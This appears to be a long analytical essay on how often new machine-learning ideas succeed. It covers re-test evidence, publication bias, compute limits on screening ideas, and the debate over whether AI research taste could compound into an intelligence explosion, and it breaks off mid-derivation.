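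Pruning removes parameters from a trained network to make it smaller. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 81 papers and concluded that pruning clearly works, and that several methods can shrink a network considerably with little or no loss of accuracy. But they could not tell whether the newer methods were better than the older ones. More than a quarter of the papers included no comparison with any earlier pruning method, and another quarter included a comparison with only one. The reviewed work used 195 combinations of dataset and network, and the most popular combination appeared in only 22 papers.

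Blalock and colleagues also pruned more than 800 networks. They found that which of two methods appeared better could depend on the trained network they started from, even when the networks had the same architecture. In 2023, *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* was still addressing the fairness of comparisons in this field. The evidence shows that claims about pruning are unreliable, but it doesn't show that new ideas failed.

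### From these fields to new ideas in general

Pruning aside, the re-tests are good evidence that most of the claimed gains in these fields came from backbones, tuning, copied baselines and luck rather than from the new idea. People who think that most ideas fail go further and conclude that new ideas in general rarely work.

A serious argument for that step is that published ideas have already passed two filters, their authors' judgement and selection for publication. If even these ideas mostly fail, those that never reached publication should do worse.

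The argument can be put in numbers. Let b be the share of all tried ideas that really are improvements. Let q be the chance that a real improvement ends up as a published win, and p the chance that a useless idea does. Then r, the share of published wins that are real, follows from

$$\frac{r}{1-r}=\frac{q}{p}\cdot\frac{b}{1-b}$$

If real improvements are at least as likely to get published as useless ideas, q/p is at least 1 and b can't be higher than r, even if publication is a very poor filter. In the larger recommender study, 1 method in 12 survived, so r is about 8%. If a real improvement is twice as likely to get published as a useless idea, b is about 4%.

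The weak point is r, because nobody chose these fields at random. Re-tests take a lot of effort, and researchers run them where they already suspect a problem. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach open their paper with similar earlier findings, including one where very simple methods had mostly beaten a recent neural recommender. Musgrave and colleagues also list earlier critiques, including those of GANs, pruning and recommenders. Both recommender studies chose papers systematically, which prevents cherry-picking within a field but doesn't correct for the choice of field. Suppose new ideas had stopped working in 10 fields out of 100, and researchers had a good sense of which 10. Half a dozen re-tests could then all show no gains while the other 90 fields were making progress.

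The timing of the re-tests also matters, because they tend to be done when new ideas in a field are adding little. Melis and colleagues point out that when deep networks were first replacing shallower ones, the gains tended to be large enough to show up even in badly controlled experiments. Careful re-tests become necessary when the differences between competing methods are small.

Language modelling shows how misleading this can be. In 2017, the same year that Melis and colleagues reported that the old LSTM still beat its newer rivals, researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, which processes all the words of a passage in parallel instead of reading them one by one. It soon replaced even well-tuned LSTMs. The re-test had been right about the recurrent designs it covered, but its findings did not extend to a design without recurrence. Transformers also improved document search, the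 subject of the 2009 complaint. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues cite one of that field's critics, Jimmy Lin, who still found papers that compared neural methods only with weak baselines but accepted that Transformers had brought real progress on some tasks.

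## The case that research incentives and crude tests are to blame

On a rival view, the re-tests are sound, but a gain that vanishes under fair tuning is much stronger evidence about how people write, review and check papers than about how many good ideas there are. The same pool of ideas can produce a reliable or an unreliable literature, depending on how well people test them and which results they publish.

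### How a worthless idea becomes a published gain

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, argue that researchers who have to publish regularly avoid projects likely to end in a negative result, such as a new method that doesn't beat the existing ones. A small change to a standard model is a safe choice because it takes little time to code. If the score goes up by a point, the researcher can publish the result. If it doesn't, they have lost little time and can try another change.

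The author then decides how hard to tune the old method. Careful tuning takes compute and can only shrink the gain in the paper. Nobody else has much reason to do it either. Karl and colleagues point out that a researcher who re-implements and benchmarks old methods could propose a new one instead and have a much better chance of publication.

Even with equal tuning, an author can produce a false gain by trying several versions of an idea on several datasets and giving the most space to whatever worked. If a worthless idea has a 5% chance of appearing to win each comparison, its chance of at least one win in seven independent comparisons is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Authors can also get lucky with the tests their field uses. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that many factors besides a method's merit can decide which methods look best.

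Reviewers often reward the wrong things. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, write that peer review "places a premium on technical novelty". Perhaps to satisfy reviewers, authors propose many changes at once and skip the ablations, which are experiments that remove one change at a time. Readers then can't tell which change produced the gain, or whether tuning did. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers ask whether they would have accepted the paper if the authors had done a worse job. By that test, a paper with one simple idea that works and two negative results should rank above one that looks like more work because it combines all three ideas, but reports the same improvement.

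They concede that sloppiness can be worth it. The 2012 paper that made deep networks dominant in image classification combined several techniques without ablations, and some of them later proved unnecessary. Waiting for the ablations might have done the field more harm than good. The example also shows that it matters a lot whether one counts papers or ideas, since the paper was a huge success even though several of its ideas were not.

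Failed attempts mostly stay unpublished, so other teams repeat them. If ten teams test the same worthless idea, each with a 5% chance of a false win, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets a publishable result. Readers see that result but not the failures, and so do AI systems that learn about research from papers. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) warns that a literature with too few failed experiments "under-teaches falsification".

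### Evidence of weak baselines and selective reporting

Lipton and Steinhardt describe their account of the causes as speculative, and Karl and colleagues mostly argue from experience. The best numbers come from physics, where researchers train neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard programs do. A standard program can run faster if its user accepts a less accurate answer, so speed comparisons are fair only at equal accuracy.

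McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 82 articles that compared such a network with a standard program on speed or computation required. Of the 76 that reported a win for the network, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline, either because the standard program was a slow one or because it was producing a far more accurate answer than the network. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons, mostly from highly cited articles, with stronger baselines. The standard program won seven. One network that was supposedly 24 times faster was actually 10 times slower. Two others were still faster, but by 7 times instead of up to 1,000.

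Some of this could be honest ignorance, since choosing a good standard program takes expertise that many machine-learning researchers lack. To look for selective reporting, McGreivy and Hakim randomly sampled 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, which specialists know to be slower than standard programs on these problems. Only 5 of the 60 (8%) mentioned the speed comparison in the abstract, and 7 mentioned it anywhere. Of the 76 articles that claimed a win, 61 (80%) reported it in the abstract.

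Other fields show similar patterns. *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (2025) examined 21 papers on recognizing emotions from brain and body signals. Only 4 acknowledged published results better than their own, and 13 left out at least three better models. Some psychology journals accept studies before anyone knows the results, a format called a registered report. According to figures in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), 96% of ordinary psychology papers had positive results, compared with 44% of registered reports. Part of that gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses.

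So publication is a weak filter, and many failures stay hidden. But this evidence doesn't show that the ideas are better than they look. A network that is 10 times slower than the old program is a failed idea, whatever the reason it was published. To defend the ideas, supporters of the rival view have to show that a low survival rate in re-tests is compatible with a high success rate.

### From survival rate to success rate

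Suppose that 100 of 1,000 ideas are real improvements, and that each real improvement has an 80% chance of being published as a win, which is called the power. The false-positive rate, f, is the chance that a worthless idea is also published as a win. If f is 0.05, the literature contains 80 real improvements and 45 worthless ideas, so 64% of its claims are true. If weak baselines raise f to 0.30, the literature contains 270 worthless ideas and only 23% of its claims are true. A re-tester would find the first literature fairly sound and the second mostly wrong, although both came from the same 1,000 ideas.

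In general, if p is the success rate (which the previous section called b), then

$$\text{share of published claims that are true}=\frac{\text{power}\times p}{\text{power}\times p+f\,(1-p)}$$

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, made this kind of reasoning famous in medicine. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, pointed out that it is simpler in odds, as in the previous section. Run backwards, with r as the share of published claims that survive an error-free re-test, it becomes

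$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{f}{\text{power}}\times\frac{r}{1-r}$$

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, re-tested 19 changes to the Transformer, and 2 gave a clear gain at the smaller of two model sizes. The odds of survival are therefore 2/17. With a power of 0.8 and f at 0.5, p comes out at about 7%. Other values of f give very different answers:

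| Chance that a worthless idea becomes a published win (f) | Implied success rate (p) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7% |
| 0.30 | 4.2% |
| 0.50 | 6.8% |
| 0.80 | 10.5% |

The same two survivors are consistent with success rates that differ by a factor of 14. The small sample adds uncertainty, because with 2 survivors out of 19, the long-run survival rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 33%.

Nobody knows f for machine learning, since measuring it would require counting the worthless ideas that never became papers. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, objected that Ioannidis's argument was partly circular, because his model built in assumptions that severely weakened the evidence any study could provide. The backward calculation has a similar weakness, because the value chosen for f largely determines p.

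*Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* addresses another problem with the formula, which classifies every hypothesis as true or false. Few changes to a neural network have an effect of exactly zero, so p depends on how large a gain must be to count as a win.

The table also shows how much incentives alone could explain. A higher f implies a higher success rate, because a filter that lets nearly everything through leaves the published ideas about as good as the unpublished ones. But as the previous section showed, p can't exceed the survival rate, here 10.5%, unless publication favours worthless ideas over good ones.

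Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, gives some reasons to think publication could be that perverse. Reviewers often treat complexity and scale as signs of depth, so a simple idea tested on a small model may lose to an elaborate system with a slightly better score. Researchers with little compute may never test their ideas the way reviewers expect. If 20% of real improvements and 50% of worthless ideas became published wins, the two survivors would imply a success rate of 23%.

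Diaz-Rodriguez does not measure how many good ideas disappear this way. As a remedy, Diaz-Rodriguez proposes judging an idea by whether a specially designed experiment shows the behaviour the idea predicts, but acknowledges that researchers could unconsciously design such experiments to confirm the story they prefer, which is harder to do with a shared benchmark.

### Good ideas that re-tests reject

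The calculation above assumed that re-tests make no mistakes. If they miss some real improvements, the survival rate and the success rate calculated from it are both too low. Suppose a re-test detects only 40% of real improvements and never passes a worthless idea. The two survivors then suggest about five real improvements among the 19, and with f at 0.5 the implied success rate rises from 7% to 18%.

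Testing every method with one fixed recipe can miss an improvement that needs its own settings, as nearly happened with the metric-learning loss FastAP. Zhao and colleagues tested this way and acknowledge that it disadvantages methods designed for a different recipe.

A re-test can also miss an improvement because it doesn't reproduce the method faithfully. Zhao and colleagues tested HyperConnections, a method that changes how information passes between a network's layers. Their shared code couldn't accommodate part of the design, so they tested a reduced version, which did worse than the baseline. The positive result they cite for HyperConnections came from the full design in a far larger model. The re-test could have failed because part of the design was missing, or because the method may not work at the smaller size.

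Guarding against false wins means missing more real improvements. If a researcher tests 19 worthless changes at the usual 5% level, there is a 62% chance that at least one appears to make a difference. Zhao and colleagues therefore set a much stricter threshold. Given their noise floor, a method tested with one seed had to beat the baseline by about 0.63 percentage points. A change that truly added 0.5 points would pass only about a quarter of the time.

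Later counts of ideas that work can also miss earlier successes. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) found that two closely related changes to the Transformer's internal layers, GeGLU and SwiGLU, improved on the standard design. By 2026 SwiGLU was part of the baseline that Zhao and colleagues used, and GeGLU only matched it. That result is correct, but counting only the ideas that beat the 2026 baseline leaves out the earlier success.

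### The reply from those who think most ideas fail

People who think that most ideas fail have answers to much of this. Narang and colleagues also used a fixed recipe, but they considered whether faulty implementations or unsuitable settings could explain why so few changes helped. They asked the researchers behind 12 techniques to check the code, and six replied, all confirming that it was correct. The team also tried 25 configurations of one technique, the Universal Transformer, and none matched the baseline.

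They add that if unsuitable settings were the main problem, at least a few methods should have worked well with the shared ones by chance, yet very few did better than the baseline. They also argue that a useful improvement shouldn't depend much on its settings. That is a reasonable demand from an engineer who can't re-tune a large model for every new idea, but an idea that fails to meet it may still work with careful tuning.

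This reply is only moderately strong. Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 variants, so six confirmations cover few of them, and they tuned only one method at length. Many of the changes that did help had been developed in the same codebase they used for the re-test. We would expect this if details of code and settings decide which ideas appear to work, although the people who built that codebase may also have had better ideas than most.

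The equal-tuning tests of LSTMs, GANs and metric learning are a better answer, because most of the claimed gains shrank there too, and unsuitable settings can't explain that. Unsuitable settings are still a serious concern in the fixed-recipe tests that researchers rely on for large language models.

### Testers with no paper to publish

If good ideas are scarce, people who test ideas without needing to publish should also see low success rates. If the publishing system is the problem, they should find clearly more good ideas than the re-tests suggest.

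Such testers can also report every result, which makes the calculation easier. If w is the share of all tested ideas that appear to win, then

$$p=\frac{w-f}{\text{power}-f}$$

and here f and the power describe only the test, so the tester can measure both. Entering the unchanged baseline as if it were a new idea, many times with new seeds, shows how often a worthless idea wins. Entering known improvements shows how often the test detects a real one. With the 44% of positive results in psychology's registered reports, a power of 0.8 and f at 0.05, the formula gives a success rate of 52%. In that field, then, a biased literature could exist alongside plenty of correct hypotheses. Psychologists may choose hypotheses that are already likely to be true, though, so the figure can't be carried over to machine learning.

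When large software companies test product changes in controlled experiments, success rates of only 10–20% are common. Product changes aren't training methods, and the teams have their own reasons to want a win, but journals can't be blamed for the low rates.

Automated research agents are a closer comparison because they can log every attempt, but they may propose different ideas from those people would publish. The cleanest test would use ideas researchers wrote down before seeing any results. A separate team would tune each idea and the baseline equally, then publish all the results, whatever they showed. A success rate of 5–10% would support the view that good ideas are scarce, while a rate of 30% or more would mean that publishing and crude re-tests had been hiding many good ones.

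## The case that screening ideas saves only a bounded amount of compute

A laboratory that tests every idea it has spends compute on the failures as well as the successes. If 5% of ideas work, it runs twenty tests for each success, compared with about three if 30% work. A good screen would avoid most of the failed tests, but after that there would be little compute left to save. People who make this argument therefore expect better selection to reduce the compute that research needs once, without further savings later.

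### The ceiling for a perfect screen

Let p be the fraction of ideas that work and c the compute needed to test one idea. A laboratory needs 1/p tests on average to get one success, so each success takes c/p of compute. With a screen that used no compute and never made a mistake, the laboratory would test only ideas that work, and each success would take c. Screening can therefore cut the compute per success by at most a factor of 1/p, which is about 33 when 3% of ideas work, 10 when 10% do, and 2 when half do.

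The p in this formula must be the success rate of the ideas the laboratory would otherwise have tested, because researchers already reject most of their ideas before testing them. If 2% of all their ideas would work, but 20% of the ones they choose to test do, their own selection already saves a factor of ten out of a possible fifty. A perfect screen could then save only another factor of five.

Some researchers think even less remains. The research group Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). One said that many people are already very good at choosing experiments, and that noise in the results limits how good anyone can get.

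### What an imperfect screen saves

Real screens reject some good ideas and let through some bad ones. Let t be the share of good ideas that pass, and f the share of bad ideas that pass (in the previous section, f described publication instead). Take 1,000 ideas of which 30 are good, and a screen with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2. It passes 24 good ideas and 194 bad ones, so the laboratory runs 218 tests for 24 successes. That is about 9 tests per success instead of 33, a saving of 3.7. In general,

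$$\text{saving}=\frac{t}{p\,t+f\,(1-p)}$$

| Screen | 3% of ideas work | 10% work | 50% work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 80% of good ideas, 20% of bad | 3.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Passes 50% of good ideas, 5% of bad | 7.9 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Passes 80% of good ideas, 2% of bad | 18 | 8.2 | 1.95 |
| Perfect | 33 | 10 | 2 |

As p falls towards zero, the saving approaches t/f, which is 4 for the first screen. A low success rate therefore raises the ceiling, but a mediocre screen stays far below it. When good ideas are rare, most of the ideas that pass are bad, so rejecting bad ideas matters more than keeping every good one. At a 3% success rate, the second screen saves twice as much as the first, even though it rejects half of the good ideas. The laboratory has to come up with more ideas to replace the good ones it loses, which is worthwhile only if ideas are easy to come up with.

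Adding a second screen can increase the saving a lot. If both screens were as accurate as the first one, made independent mistakes, and an idea had to pass both, 64% of good ideas and 4% of bad ones would get through. When 3% of ideas are good, the saving would be a factor of 11. But two runs of the same language model would probably share many of their mistakes. How accurately people and models can predict results is a separate, empirical question.

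The formula also shows why the benefit comes only once. Suppose the easy ideas run out and the success rate drops from 5% to 1%. Without a screen, the number of tests per success rises from 20 to 100. With the first screen in the table, it rises from about 6 to about 26. The screen still saves compute, but each success takes more than four times as much as before. To keep the compute per success steady, the laboratory would have to keep improving the screen, and even a perfect screen could not bring it below c.

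### The costs that remain

Screening also takes compute. The laboratory has to propose and judge 1/(p × t) ideas for each success, or about 42 with the first screen at a 3% success rate. If judging an idea takes 5% as much compute as testing it, the first screen's saving falls from a factor of 3.7 to 3.0, and a perfect screen's saving falls from 33 to 12.5. No screen can then save more than a factor of 20, however rare good ideas are, because the laboratory still has to judge every idea it would otherwise have tested.

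Winners also need to be confirmed, with more seeds or at a larger size. If confirming a winner takes as much compute as ten ordinary tests, each success takes the compute of 43 tests without a screen and 11 with a perfect one, so a perfect screen reduces compute by a factor of 3.9 instead of 33. This understates the saving a little, because some apparent winners are false and a screen would have stopped many of them earlier. But confirmation may take the most compute for the ideas that matter most. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

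Then there is all the compute that screening doesn't touch, such as the final training run of a new model. If idea tests use a share s of the compute and screening makes them S times cheaper, then

$$\text{overall saving}=\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/S}$$

When half of all compute goes to testing ideas, cutting the compute for those tests tenfold reduces the total only 1.8-fold, and even tests that used no compute would reduce it only twofold. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some experts at a 2025 workshop expected the parts of AI research that AI can't automate to hold back the whole field in the same way.

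Estimates of s differ widely, even for one company in one year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. If all those experiments were idea tests, making them use a tenth of the compute would reduce the total by a factor of 5.3. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, rely on a press report that OpenAI spent three times as much on training compute as on research compute that year. That would make s 25%, and the same tenfold saving would reduce the total by a factor of only 1.3. The estimates may differ partly because a trial run of a new training method could count as either research or training. Some experiments don't test new ideas, so the 5.3 figure may overstate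 what a screen could save.

These figures are for a laboratory that produces the same results with less compute. It could instead keep its testing budget and find ten times as many improvements. Its models would then improve ten times as fast only if it could use all of those improvements without needing more compute outside testing.

### Unlimited thinking, fixed compute

Economists have a standard model for this kind of problem, in which two inputs can partly replace each other. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson applies it to AI research:

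$$Y=\left[\alpha K^{\rho}+(1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Y is the pace of progress in AI software, K is compute, and L is labour, the thinking that people or AI systems do. The share α sets how much compute matters relative to labour at the starting point. The substitution parameter ρ sets how easily compute and labour can replace each other. When ρ is 0, doubling labour always speeds up progress by the same percentage. When ρ is below 0, extra labour helps less and less unless compute grows too.

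Suppose K and L both equal 1 today, so Y is also 1. If ρ is negative and L grows without limit while K stays at 1, the labour term approaches zero and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal shares (α = 1/2), this maximum speed is 2^(−1/ρ). Screening is one way of using thought to save compute, so the limit covers the gains from screening together with those from anything else researchers might do with the same chips.

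| ρ | 1,000 times the labour, equal shares | Unlimited labour, equal shares | Unlimited labour, compute's share two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

Davidson assumes equal shares, and the last column shows how much the top speed depends on that assumption. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts compute's share at about two-thirds, which would lower the top speed at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to 7.6.

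Nobody has unlimited labour, but AI companies may get close enough for the ceiling to matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's chips for running models could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. At ρ = −0.4, multiplying the labour by 1,000 already gives 86% of the top speed. But this labour also runs on chips, which can't run experiments at the same time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

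### The dispute over ρ

The research organization Epoch AI used this model to argue against a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without any more hardware. Epoch acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research. It used as an example a ρ of about −0.4, from a study of how easily American factories can replace workers with machines. If AI research is similar, Epoch argued, the explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

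Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide. Studies of this kind typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more. They measure the effect of more workers but not of smarter or faster ones. They also tend to find higher values of ρ over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganize to use whatever is plentiful. AI systems might reorganize in days. These are good reasons to distrust −0.4, but we can't work out the right number from them.

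A stronger objection is that researchers need experiments, and compute is only a means to run them. If better software halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality with the same chips. The supposedly fixed input then grows during the explosion. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and that better software doesn't increase their number because the largest models keep growing. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

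Davidson also considers a maximum speed-up below 10 times implausible, given everything a laboratory could do with abundant labour. This is mostly intuition, and Forethought's interviews give it only limited support. Only one of the five researchers estimated an overall speed-up above 10 times when imagining 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. But those copies were no smarter than the existing staff, whereas Davidson is considering superintelligent researchers.

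Finally, Davidson argues that a laboratory needs only one route to better AI that doesn't depend on large experiments. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) similarly argues that projects with vast amounts of labour could move to research that needs less compute.

Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would therefore hold back an explosion only in its late stages. That range still allows a ceiling on how much adding labour can speed up progress, but the ceiling is at least 32 times if labour and compute have equal shares. The value of ρ within the range also makes a large difference fairly early on. With 1,000 times the labour, progress is 10 times as fast at −0.2 and 32 times as fast at 0.

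The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised a different objection in the comments on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the forum version of Davidson's note. He argued that over 13 years, the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and the labour by only three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, labour should by now limit progress so much that more compute would barely help. If they had been in balance at the start and ρ were −0.4, a company should now be spending about 1% as much on compute as on researchers, but AI companies actually spend enormous sums on compute.

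Greenblatt also asked how fast an AI company would progress if its staff thought ten times more slowly and its best researcher were only as good as OpenAI's median one. If it would progress about ten times more slowly, it would be a strange coincidence for the benefits of better researchers to stop at exactly OpenAI's current level. Greenblatt did see a way to defend the idea of a ceiling, using a model in which more compute always helps but the extra speed from labour has a limit.

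Davidson accepted the historical argument against the simple model, but thought it much weaker if K counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The number of such experiments has not grown by orders of magnitude, so labour would not have become the bottleneck. The dispute depends less on the value of ρ than on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. If they can, the historical evidence counts against a low ceiling.

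### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure directly how well compute and labor substitute for each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If the companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution σ, the percentage change in compute per employee when the relative price changes by 1%. Since ρ = 1 − 1/σ, there is a ceiling only if σ is below 1.

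With raw compute, the estimate of σ was 2.58, which means there is no ceiling. With near-frontier experiments counted instead, it was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra labour without extra experiments would achieve nothing.

The data can't settle which version is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how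 much more progress they would make with twice as much of either.

Newer work hasn't filled the gap. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a σ of 0.61 (a ρ of about −0.64), with a range for σ from 0 to 0.83. But Tadepalli takes the central value from an Epoch model of the wider economy, and says the analysis doesn't cover bottlenecks in compute for experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that the extent to which compute limits frontier research "is not publicly established".

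The interviews give another rough check. Overall, the researchers thought that 900 times as much labour might make progress 2 to 20 times as fast. With equal shares, that range implies a ρ from about −1 to −0.07, which is nearly the whole range in dispute.

### What the bound leaves out

The 1/p ceiling is arithmetically correct, but it assumes that the pool of ideas is fixed, every test uses the same amount of compute, all successes are equally valuable, and researchers learn nothing from failures.

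Generating better ideas raises p, the fraction of ideas that succeed. If every success is worth the same, this can't save more than perfect screening would, because p can't go above 1. But successes differ in size. Suppose that of 1,000 ideas, 27 are worth one unit each and 3 are worth 100 each. Testing all 1,000 yields about a third of a unit per test. Testing only the best three yields 100 units per test, about 300 times as much, whereas the limit for equal successes, 1/p, is only 33. The laboratory then needs new ideas of the same quality to keep up that rate.

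Using less compute per experiment lowers c, which is held fixed when calculating the ceiling. A laboratory can do this by running smaller experiments, stopping hopeless ones early or avoiding bugs. Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how much this would help. Their estimates for running experiments at the smallest useful scale ranged from a 5% speed-up to a tenfold one. One researcher warned that some methods work only in large models and would fail small tests.

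Learning more from each result matters because researchers use past results to choose new ideas. A failed experiment can show why an idea failed and what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the whole cycle of designing experiments and interpreting the results. AI models planned experiments for eight research problems, and the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model. The study compared the compute each model needed to reach a given score with what the best human expert on that problem needed. The best model was 2.3 times as efficient as those experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A gain of this kind doesn't come only from rejecting bad ideas, so 1/p doesn't limit it, and it could keep growing if models with better research taste help build their successors.

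## The case that savings from better selection compound

Daniel Kokotajlo's *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* gives the fullest argument that research taste could keep improving from one AI system to the next. Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses "taste" broadly, to cover everything from thinking of experiments to interpreting their results.

### Why human skill may be far from the limit

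Kokotajlo starts from a guess that the very best researchers learn about ten times as much per experiment as those at the 90th percentile of their profession. The distribution has a heavy tail, and he sees no sign that the best researchers cluster near an upper limit.

The best researchers and the merely good ones have nearly the same brain size, genes and experience, so the causes of this gap look tiny. Kokotajlo argues that in a human population trillions of times larger, some people with similar brains would have at least ten times the taste of the best scientist alive. Artificial minds can differ from human brains much more than human brains differ from each other. If they could differ by up to a factor of a thousand in size, experience and other respects, he would be surprised if the best were only ten times better than people, because evolution has produced brains in only a small part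 of that range.

Better research taste means fewer experiments for the same progress. At the extreme, a researcher could work out the next design from experiments that other people have already run. Suppose an AI as good as the top human experts does enough research to double its own taste, then doubles it again. If the second doubling takes less time than the first, taste improves faster and faster until conditions change. Kokotajlo calls this a "Tastularity", though he treats the faster second doubling as only a possibility. He adds that better taste combines with faster thinking, more copies of the AI and better coding, so together they could make progress accelerate even if better taste alone would not.

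The tenfold gap is an impression, and achievement is a poor measure of taste. Famous researchers get more compute, stronger colleagues and first choice of problems, and some were lucky. If their brains and training are almost the same as other people's, luck and position may explain much of the gap. But Kokotajlo's conclusion that taste can go well beyond the human level doesn't depend on the full factor of ten. Estimating how much work each doubling takes is harder, and differences between people provide little evidence about that.

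### Forecasters' estimates of taste

The AI Futures Project put a number on taste in its forecasting model of December 2025. It assumed that a researcher three standard deviations above the median has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, and that every further standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor:

$$\text{taste}=3.7^{\,z/3}$$

where z is the number of standard deviations above the median. Each standard deviation then multiplies taste by 1.55, and a doubling takes about 1.6 of them. An AI nine standard deviations above the median human would have about 50 times the median taste. The project also put an upper limit on taste, so growth in the model falls below this curve at high levels.

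The evidence for the formula is a survey with twelve responses. The forecasters used it to compare the growth in taste per standard deviation over two ranges, from the 90th percentile to the top and from the median to the top. The formula predicts a ratio of 1 between them. The ratio was 1.01 if the respondents had a population of 1,000 researchers in mind and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind, but the forecasters advise great caution about so small a survey. It also covers only human researchers, so the value at nine standard deviations is an extrapolation, and the upper limit is a guess. The model also averages taste across a company's staff, even though the best few people often set the direction for everyone else.

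This formula is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's tenfold gap. Under it, a researcher three standard deviations above the median has only about twice the taste of one at the 90th percentile. A researcher with ten times as much would have to be more than six standard deviations above the median, which on a bell curve is rarer than one person in ten billion. Either the tail is much heavier than the formula allows or the gap is smaller than Kokotajlo thinks.

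The project's later updates moved its dates using evidence about coding speed, revenue and overall pace, which all matter for a forecast but don't measure taste. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways of predicting when AI will automate coding, one based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and one based on revenue. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up AI and employ the best human team in the world. The main reason for the change was an outside estimate of how fast one company is progressing, discussed below.

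### Training on the results of experiments

In a reply to Kokotajlo, Greenblatt suggests that a laboratory could build better taste by training a model to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, small and large. Unlike a person, a model can learn from that many experiments, and each result gives it clear feedback. The laboratory would then run the experiments it could learn the most from and skip those whose results the model could already predict with confidence.

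By a rough calculation, better selection could make each test about five times as informative. A pass-or-fail test of an idea with a 3% chance of working yields 0.19 bits of information on average, because the idea nearly always fails, while a test of an idea with a 50% chance yields one bit. That is the most a pass-or-fail test can yield on average, so to learn more per test, the laboratory would have to use the details of a result, such as how the loss changed during training. A more informative test isn't necessarily more valuable, because a 3% chance of a huge improvement may be worth more than an even chance of a small one.

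If better software makes AI systems twice as efficient, the simplest assumption is that they do twice as much research work on the same chips. Greenblatt thinks the work might grow faster, as efficiency to the power 1.3, or about 2.5 times for each doubling, because better software can also improve taste. But he says he has no strong view on how much taste adds.

### The condition for acceleration

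Progress accelerates only if a gain in capability raises research output per unit of compute by more than it makes the next idea harder to find. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If research output per unit of compute grows as A to the power a, and the research needed for the next 1% improvement grows as A to the power d, then

$$\text{pace of progress}\;\propto\;\frac{A^{a}}{A^{d}}=A^{\,a-d}$$

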